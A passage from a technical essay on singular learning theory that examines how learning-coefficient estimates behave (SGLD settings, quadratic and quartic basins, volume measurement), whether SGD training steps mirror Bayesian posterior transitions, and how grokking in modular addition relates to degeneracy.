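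In a quadratic basin, a direction with curvature h reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−s·N·(nβh + γ)) of its final contribution after N steps. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments used s = 2 × 10⁻⁷, about 3,000 steps, γ = 1 and 50,000 images. At these settings, a direction reaches half its final contribution only if its curvature is about 0.25 or more. Many flatter directions would count fully in a long enough run but contribute little in a run this short. The effect is roughly the same as raising γ from 1 to 1,200.

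Estimates can also be negative, although λ cannot. This happens when w* is not a minimum, or when the sampler moves into a region of lower loss. For a loss with a constant gradient g and no curvature, Cai shows that the estimate is −(nβ)²·|g|²/γ. With nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 gives about −7,500. Cai's digit networks had an average estimate of −3,161 after one pass through the training data. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter runs or a larger γ, but shorter runs explore less and a large γ can outweigh the effect of the loss.

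Cai uses an alternative that does not require L_n(w*), based on a proposal by Toru Imai. The variance of the gamma distribution is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. This estimate cannot be negative if the loss is measured exactly, but a slope raises it instead of lowering it. Measuring the loss on small batches adds noise, which made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance halfway through one set of runs.

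### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test of these estimates because their exact learning coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues built hundreds of them, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers' estimates agreed closely for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

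The early tests on linear networks compared estimates with the global learning coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the local one. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead tested five samplers at minima with known local λ:

- Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error there was close to zero, many runs diverged.
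- Two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked minima in the right order more often. Both were somewhat too high at typical minima.
- With too large a step, RMSProp-SGLD failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

Little theory explains these successes. Existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, whose gradient exceeds that limit when N is above 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the accuracy of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

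The tests also leave out valleys such as x² + y⁴, the kind of degeneracy that matters most here. Deep linear networks have no such valleys, so accurate results on them do not show that the estimator handles quartic directions in a large network.

### In a quadratic basin, the estimate counts eigenvalues

Suppose that w* is a minimum and the loss around it is exactly quadratic, so that it rises by ½·Σ hᵢuᵢ², where the hᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues. The sampling density is then Gaussian, and the variance of uᵢ is 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). Multiplying the mean rise in loss by nβ gives

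estimate = ½·Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) = ½·Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + c), with c = γ/(nβ).

This is half of the effective parameter count that David MacKay introduced in the early 1990s to measure how many parameters the data determine. A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is well above the threshold c, exactly ¼ if it equals c, and almost nothing if it is well below c.

The table shows the calculation for a basin with six directions, using 100,000 examples. The threshold is 0.000115 for γ = 1 and 0.0115 for γ = 100.

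| Eigenvalue | Contribution with γ = 1 | Contribution with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 0.01 | 0.494 | 0.232 |
| 0.0001 | 0.232 | 0.004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.73 | 1.23 |

The true λ is 2.5, half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Neither estimate is close to it, even with perfect sampling, because at this precision the smallest curvatures are indistinguishable from zero.

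This calculation is the best argument that degeneracy and flatness are the same thing. In a quadratic basin, the estimate can be predicted from the Hessian eigenvalues without singular learning theory. The estimate is also closely related to Smith and Le's repaired determinant, in which each eigenvalue h adds ½·log((n·h + a)/a) to the free energy. The derivative of this term with respect to log n is ½·n·h/(n·h + a). Replacing n with nβ and a with γ gives exactly the corresponding direction's contribution to the estimate.

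Lowering curvature can also lower the estimate without changing λ. An eigenvalue that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 still contributes ½ to the true λ, but its contribution to the estimate with γ = 1 drops from 0.494 to 0.232. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates lower the estimated λ of a ResNet18, and smaller eigenvalues alone could explain this.

### Flatness means several different things

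Even in a quadratic basin, the estimate is not interchangeable with the usual measures of flatness. The next table compares three basins with 100 directions each, again with 100,000 examples and γ = 1.

| Hessian eigenvalues | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, the rest 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All 1 | 100 | 1 | 50.0 |
| All 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 49.4 |

The first two basins have the same trace, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The first has by far the largest eigenvalue and the lowest estimate. From the second basin to the third, the trace falls by a factor of 100 but the estimate hardly changes. The trace and the largest eigenvalue depend mainly on the steepest directions, whereas the estimate depends on how many directions are steep enough to exceed the threshold.

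When the setting γ is much larger than every nβh, each contribution is about nβh/(2γ), so the estimate is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. When γ is much smaller than every nonzero nβh, the estimate is half the Hessian's rank. Lau and colleagues compare their estimator with a standard flatness measure, which adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the parameters and averages the rise in loss, giving approximately ½·σ²·tr H. Their estimator samples from a density that depends on the loss, so the samples spread further in flat directions. A very short run ends before this difference develops, and the estimate is again close to a multiple of the trace.

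### Quartic directions

The estimate and the eigenvalue formula differ when higher-order terms matter. For example, the loss δy² + y⁴ in a single direction y, where δ is small and positive, has a Hessian eigenvalue of 2δ and a true λ of ½. If δ is exactly zero, λ is ¼.

Substituting y = (nβ)^(−1/4)·z turns nβ times the loss into δ·√(nβ)·z² + z⁴. The contribution therefore depends only on δ·√(nβ), apart from the small effect of γ. It drops from ½ to ¼ as δ falls below about (nβ)^(−1/2), which is 0.0107 for 100,000 examples. Integrating numerically with γ = 1 gives the following values.

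| δ | True λ | From the Hessian eigenvalue | What the estimator returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

At δ = 0.001 the eigenvalue is well above the threshold, so the formula counts the direction almost fully. But the samples spread far enough for the quartic term to dominate, and the estimator returns about half as much as the formula. At δ = 0 the formula is too low instead of too high, because it assigns nothing to a direction that still restricts the parameters. The estimator therefore responds to features of the loss that the Hessian eigenvalues don't capture. Comparing an estimate with the formula for the same spectrum and settings would show how much the higher-order terms matter, provided that w* is a minimum and the sampler has run long enough.

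The correction is at most about ¼ per direction in this example, but a network may have many such directions. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* suggests treating eigenvalues as zero in practice when they are too small to matter at the chosen noise scale. One could apply the same rule to δ, but the cutoff for a quartic direction shrinks like (nβ)^(−1/2), whereas the threshold c shrinks like 1/(nβ).

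Where solution sets cross, the estimator approaches λ very slowly. For the loss u²v², which has λ = ½ and multiplicity 2, Cai derives an exact formula for the estimate. The estimate is 0.41 with 100,000 examples and γ = 1, and would reach 0.49 only when nβ is around 3 × 10⁴². The multiplicity therefore lowers the estimate at any practical precision, which is consistent with the extra volume it adds.

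### Measuring the volume itself

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to measure V(ε) at a fixed tolerance rather than the exponent. They draw random directions from the trained parameters and search along each one for the distance at which the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities reaches a set limit, usually 0.01 nats. Averaging the distances, each raised to the power d, gives the volume. They weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the parameters, because some directions have no effect on the outputs and would otherwise make it infinite.

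For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that a random draw would land in this region is about one in 10^360,000,000. An image classifier trained to do badly on some held-out images while still fitting its training data had a smaller estimated volume than a normally trained classifier, which fits the idea that good solutions occupy more space.

The method seriously underestimates the volume, because most of the volume comes from rare directions in which the region extends very far, and a random sample almost never contains them. Scherlis and Belrose show that a typical distance reflects the average curvature rather than the product of the curvatures, so the simplest version effectively measures the trace. For example, if half of 1,000 eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.0001, a typical estimate of the unweighted volume is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. Sampling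 flatter directions more often, and correcting for this, raised the estimates considerably, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close they are to the true volume.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance ε and found that the volume scaled roughly like ε^(d/2), as in a regular model. This seems to contradict the much lower learning coefficients that others have estimated. They suggest that the KL divergence is less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian weighting hides the flat directions. A simpler explanation is the sampling method. If the divergence rises quadratically along every sampled direction, the distance at which it reaches ε is proportional to √ε. Apart from the Gaussian weighting, the estimated volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2) no matter how many flat directions the network has. The result is therefore weak evidence against a small learning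 coefficient λ.

### Does it matter that the limit is never reached?

Bushnaq and colleagues object that λ depends only on exact degeneracy, whereas a trained network implements its function with some noise. They propose a tolerance-dependent learning coefficient, λ(ε), defined as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. In their example, the loss c²w² + w⁴ with small c, the slope changes from ½ to ¼ as ε rises past about c⁴. (They print c^(1/4), apparently by mistake.) They call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count and measure it with a loss that compares the network's outputs with those at w*, so that w* is always a minimum.

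The objection is correct about what estimates measure. In the δ = 0.001 example, the estimator would need about 1.4 billion examples to come within 0.01 of the true λ. But the estimate is still meaningful at smaller n. It is exactly a weighted average of λ(ε), with weights proportional to exp(−nβε)·V(ε), provided V includes the Gaussian weighting around w*. This follows from integrating the mean rise in loss by parts. A Bayesian learner with n examples also cannot resolve arbitrarily small differences in loss, so λ(ε) at a finite tolerance can describe its behaviour better than the limiting λ.

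Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, defend estimates on similar grounds. They break the distribution of text sequences into patterns of different strength and show theoretically that estimates are insensitive to patterns whose strength is below a threshold. The estimate then describes the loss for a simplified version of the data, whose level of detail depends on nβ. In their view, this explains why estimates can be reliable even when the network is not at an exact minimum of the population loss.

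Estimates at different scales need not agree. Cai repeated the variance-based estimate on the fully trained digit networks with four widths of the Gaussian term, from half the usual value to four times that value. The average estimate rose with the width, from 70 to 228, 564 and 894. These numbers would be about equal if the basin were quadratic and every eigenvalue were either far above or far below the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were not at exact minima and the width also affected sampling errors. Still, the estimate was not stable over any range of the widths tested, so a single value means little without the settings used to obtain it.

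Scale-dependent estimates also lose one of λ's main advantages over curvature, its invariance to rescaling the weights of a ReLU network. Rescaling can move an eigenvalue across the threshold and so change the estimate. Furman and Lau found that their estimates were unaffected by rescaling only when they adjusted the sampler to the scale of each parameter.

A lower estimate also does not guarantee more posterior mass. Suppose one quadratic minimum has 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and another has 90 eigenvalues of 100, with equal loss and all other directions flat. With 100,000 examples and γ = 1, the estimate is 49.4 for the first and 45.0 for the second. Yet if each minimum has a Gaussian prior of the same width centred on it, the first has a free energy about 380 lower, so it holds vastly more posterior mass. The second would overtake it only at about 10³⁸ examples. Each estimate is the slope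 of the log volume at one scale, so the free energy depends on the estimates at every scale up to n. Scherlis and Belrose suggest running the sampler at several temperatures and combining the results into a volume, which would include the effects of both curvature and degeneracy.

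## Whether training trades loss against degeneracy as the posterior does

As the number of examples n grows, the posterior moves towards solutions that are more accurate and less degenerate. Training can look similar over time. The loss stays level, drops suddenly and levels off again, and the estimated learning coefficient λ rises at each drop. This could mean that training trades loss against λ as the posterior does, but other processes can produce the same steps.

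### Steps in the autoencoder's training

Chen and colleagues also used SGD to train their six-input autoencoder, whose posterior switches from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. Each run started close to a square, with a little random noise added to the weights. It then made 4,500 passes through 1,000 examples, in batches of 20 and with a learning rate of 0.005.

In about a quarter of 30 runs, the network moved from one polygon to another. The loss was nearly constant at each polygon and dropped quickly between them, and the estimated λ rose at every drop. One run passed through two variants of the square and then reached the pentagon. In the move to the pentagon, the loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069 and the estimated λ rose by about 2.

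In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 training runs from samples from the posterior for 100 examples. These runs paused at the same polygons, and polygons with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. The estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative, but they were in the right order.

Both starting points make this pattern likely. Chen and colleagues chose the square so that runs would pass through high-loss solutions, and the posterior at 100 examples already favours a low λ. From a start with high loss and low λ, most ways of lowering the loss would raise λ.

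None of the runs moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. With 1,000 examples the posterior already favours the hexagon, so these runs did not end where the posterior has most of its mass. Chen and colleagues suggest that this move may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment. They also note that training can miss a posterior transition when the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

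### Does every training transition have a Bayesian counterpart?

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that if training moves from one phase to another, the posterior also switches, at some n, from giving more weight to the first phase to giving more weight to the second. The hypothesis does not require training to follow every posterior transition, so the missing hexagon does not refute it. It also does not require either phase to dominate the posterior.

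A training transition that lowered the loss, λ and the constant term would refute the hypothesis, because the posterior would have no corresponding switch. But if the constant terms are equal, almost any transition that lowers the loss and raises λ corresponds to a switch in the posterior, so the hypothesis adds little to the observation that λ rises when the loss falls.

A stricter version would also require a run's transitions to follow the order of their critical sample sizes. The autoencoder runs are consistent with this, although two of the critical sample sizes are close together. The free-energy formula predicts a switch from a square to the pentagon at about 380 examples. Chen and colleagues call the evidence for two moves between highly degenerate squares inconclusive, because the predicted switches come at such small n that slight changes in λ or the constants could remove them.

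*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) found similar steps in a network that learns from rewards. The network controls a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, where the cheese is often in the top-left corner. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, the estimated λ rose and the regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell.

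Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the free-energy formula for regret and use it to predict these steps. They say the relation between this posterior and SGD remains open. In every run, λ also fell gradually during the last phase, while the network's behaviour hardly changed.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this evidence comes mostly from matching changes in λ to known events after training. Nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

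### Transformers that generalise first and memorise later

The most detailed study of a single transition is *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues. They gave transformers sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y = t·x plus noise with variance 0.125. Each sequence uses a single vector t, called the task, from a fixed list of M tasks. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

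Two methods solve this problem well:

- The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates t from the earlier pairs by least squares with a penalty on large values. It does not depend on the list, so it also works for new tasks.
- The memorising solution averages the M listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs. It has the lowest possible expected loss on sequences from the list but does badly on new tasks.

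Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The transformers all started from the same weights, but their lists of training tasks ranged in length from 1 to 32,768. One further transformer got a new task with every sequence. The loss on new tasks and the transformers' outputs showed which solution each was close to.

| Tasks in the list | Course of training |
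|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the memorising solution |
| 6 and 8 | Slightly towards the general solution, then to the memorising one |
| 16 to 128 | Close to the general solution, then to the memorising one |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 and more | To the general solution, without leaving it |

The loss on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128.

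Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free-energy formula. With few tasks, they expect the memorising solution to have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the posterior never favours the general one. With more tasks, the memorising solution should have a higher λ and a smaller advantage in loss. The posterior should then favour the general solution at first and the memorising one later.

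Their measurements partly support this. The difference in loss between the two methods shrinks as the list of tasks grows. They estimated λ at the end of training, using the transformer that always saw new tasks to represent the general solution. The estimate for the memorising transformers rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for the general solution at about the list length where the temporary general phase begins.

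Above 32 tasks, however, the estimated λ levelled off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these transformers may only partly implement the memorising solution. The shrinking difference in loss could still delay the switch, but the estimated λ no longer contributes to the delay.

The estimates during training are also less clear than the final ones. For some of the shorter lists in the 16-to-128 range, λ rose sharply when the transformer began to leave the general solution. For longer lists, the rise was weaker or absent. λ also fell late in training for all the transformers, which may have hidden other changes.

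The sampler's settings also limit what we can conclude from the estimates. Carroll and colleagues set nβ, which controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss, to 30. The usual rule, n/log n, would give about 8 million for the 154 million sequences used in training. The estimates therefore describe a much wider neighbourhood than the one that would hold the posterior mass at that n.

### Training time is not sample size

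The timing of the switch is a more serious problem for a literal reading of the theory. With 128 tasks, the transformer began to leave the general solution after about 15 million sequences. The two methods' average squared errors differ by around 1, according to a rough calculation from their formulas. If the number of sequences seen so far acted as n and the constants were equal, a switch this late would require a difference in λ of about 900,000, which is implausible because λ cannot exceed 1.3 million in a network of this size. If λ differed by only 1,000, the posterior would switch at about 9,000 sequences, or after nine training steps.

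Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to the posterior, and this calculation does not contradict that. But it means that the free-energy formula does not explain why the general solution lasts for thousands of steps, so something else must slow the change.

Another discrepancy is that transformers trained on 362 or more tasks never left the general solution. The memorising solution has a lower expected loss for every finite list, so the posterior would eventually favour it if the network can represent it. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations:

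- The transformer may be too small to memorise so many tasks accurately. Smaller transformers did have a slightly lower threshold.
- Training may have been too short. But with 362 tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum after 28,300 of the 150,000 steps, which left plenty of time for a switch.
- The transformer may lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the late fall in λ, and in similar transformers many internal weights shrink to zero at that stage.
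- Training may follow different principles from the posterior.

They do not decide between these explanations.

### Steps that come from small initial weights

Networks that start with very small weights can learn in steps even without noise. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjecture that gradient descent then passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In a linear network, each saddle corresponds to a matrix of higher rank than the last. Jacot and colleagues prove the conjecture only for the path between the first two saddles.

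A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a linear network has two 2 × 2 weight matrices, and its target matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.5, the strengths of two independent patterns. Let w be how much of a pattern of strength s the network has learned. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, and initial weights that are balanced between the layers and aligned with the patterns, w follows

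dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

At first w grows in proportion to its own size, so it stays small for a long time if its starting value w₀ is tiny. It then rises quickly and levels off at s, reaching half of s at time log(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s). For w₀ = 10⁻⁶, this time is 6.9 for the stronger pattern and 13.1 for the weaker one.

One can calculate the Hessian at each plateau, taking the loss as half the squared error.

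| Patterns learned | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 | 0 |
| The stronger one | 0.125 | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |

The first two plateaus have negative eigenvalues, so they are saddles and not minima, and an estimated λ there is hard to interpret.

The posterior would also learn the stronger pattern first, but its timing depends differently on pattern strength. Leaving out a pattern of strength s raises the loss by s²/2, so for a fixed gap Δλ and equal constants, the posterior switches to the solution that includes the pattern when n/log n = 2Δλ/s². Halving s roughly quadruples the critical sample size, apart from the logarithm, but only about doubles the training time. The training time also depends on the initial weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear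 Networks* (2026) proves that the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of the inverse initial scale, while the time needed to reach the next saddle stays of order one. Experiments could therefore distinguish the two explanations by changing the strength of a pattern or the size of the initial weights.

Gradient noise does not change this much. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) finds that SGD learns the patterns in the same order as gradient descent without noise but usually takes longer. In the paper's model, the noise along a pattern peaks shortly before the network has fully learned it.

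How far this explanation extends beyond linear networks is less certain. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows the jumps in a simplified linear model. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proofs for nonlinear networks cover two-layer networks with particular training data, and the full course of training in deeper networks is still an open problem. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that experiments with deep ReLU networks show several plateaus in a row.

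The autoencoder's steps also fit this explanation, since those runs started close to a point where the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues see the two ideas as compatible. They suggest that singular learning theory could explain these results in general, with λ replacing the separate complexity measures that researchers have devised for each model. In the linear example, however, the equation for w predicts the order and timing of the steps without λ.

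### Noise that pulls networks into simpler subnetworks

Gradient noise can also hold a network in a simple state. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. For example, if a unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, then their gradients are also zero and they stay at zero. Similarly, two units in the same layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

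The noise also shrinks as the parameters approach such a set, so each step multiplies the distance to the set by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The distance averaged over all runs does not change, but one step with each factor multiplies the distance by 0.75, so a typical run moves closer to the set.

With one parameter θ and the set at θ = 0, the set attracts SGD when

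L″(0) + ½·D″(0) > 0,

where D(θ) measures the strength of the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The curvature L″(0) can be negative, so strong noise can hold SGD at a saddle or even at a local maximum of the training loss. The posterior would move away from such a point as n grew. This effect also differs from the drift along valleys, where noise chooses among solutions of equal loss.

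Strong noise stops a two-layer linear network from learning patterns whose strength is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, so the network can start to learn some of these patterns. The closer it was to the simple state, the longer this takes. After a cut in the learning rate, the loss could therefore plateau and then drop, with no change in n.

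Chen, Kunin and colleagues found signs of collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Many units had almost the same weights as others in their layer. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, but changing the batch size had mixed effects, which the simple formula does not predict. Training longer at a high learning rate before lowering it also left fewer independent units and gave higher test accuracy afterwards.

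They counted independent units but did not estimate λ. The sets they study include networks with dead units and some with copied units. In small tanh networks, the extra degeneracy of these units lowers λ, so collapse would probably lower λ in larger networks too. Collapse might therefore explain why λ fell late in training for the transformers and for the network trained to find cheese. But the theory of collapse is about SGD, and the transformers used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The posterior account also allows λ to fall while the loss is constant, because the advantage of a lower λ grows with n. The late falls therefore do not favour either explanation.

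### Whether SGD samples from the posterior

Training would be much more closely connected to the posterior if SGD approximately sampled from it. In the classical argument, each SGD step is a gradient step plus Gaussian noise. If the noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions, and the minima are quadratic, the long-run density is proportional to exp(−L/T), where the temperature T depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

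Corlouer and colleagues list several reasons why this argument fails for neural networks. SGD's noise varies with position and is stronger in some directions than in others. The minima are degenerate, and SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would keep moving. SGD can also circulate around a critical point instead of settling into equilibrium.

In their own model, SGD without label noise learns each pattern to exactly its target strength, and the spread around that value shrinks to zero, whereas the posterior still has some spread at any finite n. With label noise, SGD keeps an approximately Gaussian spread, whose variance is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

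Even if SGD does sample from exp(−L/T), T is constant at a constant learning rate and batch size, so the distribution that SGD approaches corresponds to a single effective n. The steps before SGD reaches this equilibrium do not show how the equilibrium would change with more data. Imitating a growing n would require lowering T during training.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the sampling argument to degenerate minima. They compare SGD late in training with a particle moving through a porous material, where narrow passages slow it down. In their theory, λ describes how much low-loss space the material contains, and another number, d_s, describes how fast SGD spreads through it. The distance that the weights travel in time t grows like t^(d_s/(2λ)). From this they derive a long-run density proportional to exp(−L/D), with

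D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale at which one measures the motion. The posterior then has the same form, but with a different temperature.

The derivation assumes large batches, a steady state and a nearly constant λ within the region. The last assumption matters most here, because if λ is constant throughout a region, the result cannot show how SGD chooses between solutions with different values of λ. The derivation also describes SGD after it has settled, but the steps happen earlier. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say the theory does not fully cover optimisers such as Adam, which Carroll and colleagues used.

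Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the formula by training many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and using Langevin sampling to approximate the posterior. SGD and the posterior favoured different clusters of solutions. After correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But they had chosen ξ by comparing the formula with the SGD results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance would be. The choice of ξ can also reverse the effect of λ. When λ equals d_s, D is 1 for both ξ = 0.5 and ξ = 2, but when λ is twice d_s, D is 4 for ξ = 0.5 and ¼ for ξ = 2.

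They also confirmed the predicted inequality d_s ≤ λ in language and image models. However, they computed d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so the inequality holds whenever the exponent is at most ½, whatever positive number is used for λ. In networks trained on handwritten digits, they found that the average estimated λ is strongly correlated with how far the weights move, which is better evidence that degeneracy affects how SGD moves late in training.

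### Would the curvature account predict the same steps?

If training imitated the posterior, we would expect each drop in loss to come with a rise in curvature under the curvature account, and a rise in λ under the degeneracy account. In the linear network, the trace of the Hessian rises from 0 to 4 to 6 at these drops, even though no posterior is involved.

The learning rate's limit on curvature does not explain the autoencoder's steps. With a learning rate of 0.005, gradient descent becomes unstable only when a Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 400, far above the typical curvature at these polygons.

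Nobody appears to have tracked the Hessian eigenvalues in the runs where λ rose in steps. Chen and colleagues plot the loss and the estimated λ over time. Carroll and colleagues do not measure the Hessian, but they compare their estimator with a standard measure of expected sharpness and depict a higher λ as a sharper valley.

We can calculate the change in curvature for one of the autoencoder's steps from the exact loss formula. In this step, some runs moved from the pentagon to the variant with a slightly positive sixth bias. The sixth input's three parameters can vary without changing the loss at the pentagon, but they affect it at the variant. They raise the Hessian's rank from 14 to 17 and, for the loss as printed, add about 2.4 to its trace.

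Curvature and λ therefore rise together in this step, and the change in Hessian rank explains the whole change in λ. Measuring curvature in these runs would show whether the other steps behave the same way, but only a step in which curvature and λ moved in opposite directions could distinguish the two accounts.

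## Memorising and generalising solutions in grokking

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly gets those right too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this in small networks trained on tables of operations. The training loss is near zero both before and after the change, so it cannot explain why the network leaves the memorising solution for the generalising one. This makes grokking an unusually direct test of the two accounts. Carroll and colleagues studied the opposite change, in which transformers generalised first and memorised later.

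The usual task is addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. The network trains on a random part of the full table of p² entries. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a generalising network uses Fourier transforms to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Their measures of this structure start to change before the network generalises.

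### Early estimates of λ

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated λ for networks trained on 80% of the addition table. The estimate was about 8p for networks that generalised, for primes p up to 53. When the same kind of network was trained on a random operation, which has no rule to learn, the estimate was about 0.8p², or one per memorised example, for p up to 25. At p = 23, these formulas give about 180 for generalising and 420 for memorising. However, the two values come from different tasks, so the solutions do not compete within one posterior.

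The networks trained on p = 53 learned between four and seven separate rotation circuits, yet their λ estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect that a count based on Hessian eigenvalues would either grow with the number of circuits or be zero. So λ and Hessian rank may behave differently here, but the claim about the Hessian is theoretical.

They also estimated λ during training and reported that it followed the loss on new examples. A commenter on Panickssery and Vaintrob's post objected that the λ curve does not show where generalisation begins, and that the falling training loss could explain the curve's rise.

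Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to the time a network took to grok. On a separate regression task, a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated λ than a small model that generalised. These were different models, but this shows that a low λ does not always accompany generalisation.

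### A formula for quadratic networks

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive λ for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Suppose that the network has d inputs, K hidden units and p outputs. (Here d is the number of inputs, not the number of parameters.) Each hidden unit has d incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by a constant and dividing the outgoing ones by its square changes nothing, so only d + p − 1 directions per unit affect the function. If the directions for all K units are independent,

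λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

The formula requires several conditions:

- The network reproduces the true function exactly.
- Every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no special relation holds between the units.
- K(d + p − 1) is less than p·d(d + 1)/2, the number of coefficients in p quadratic functions of d inputs, and the units' directions do not overlap.
- The loss rises to second order whenever these coefficients change.

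For modular addition, each of the two numbers has its own p inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Then d = 2p and λ = K(3p − 1)/2. Cullen and colleagues use this value of λ as the reference for the generalising solution.

For the memorising solution, they assume that the outgoing weights fit the training data quickly while the incoming weights stay near their random starting values. With the incoming weights fixed, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. If K is less than p², the hidden units' outputs are linearly independent over the full table, so λ is exactly pK/2. The table uses the sizes from their main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024.

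| Solution | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, incoming weights fixed | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all units distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 300 distinct units | 300·(3p − 1)/2 | 23,700 |

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a higher λ to a lower one, but their formulas give the opposite order when all units are distinct. The generalising solution has the lower λ only if it uses at most 343 distinct units, about a third of the total. They allow for solutions with fewer distinct units but do not report how many their trained networks use. Spare units can also add to λ, and one whose weights are all zero contributes up to (2p − 1)/4, or about 26 here.

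The generic value is also too high for a network this wide. The full table has only 53³ = 148,877 output values, so the Hessian rank at an exact solution cannot exceed that number, half of which is about 74,438. The last condition fails because these inputs are nearly all zeros, so some changes in the coefficients don't affect the outputs.

The experiments do not settle the order either. The final estimated λ grew linearly with both p and K, as the generic formula predicts, but the memorising value, pK/2, is also linear in both. The absolute values cannot distinguish between the formulas, because changing the sampler's settings shifted the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude.

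### Which loss, and whether rank is enough

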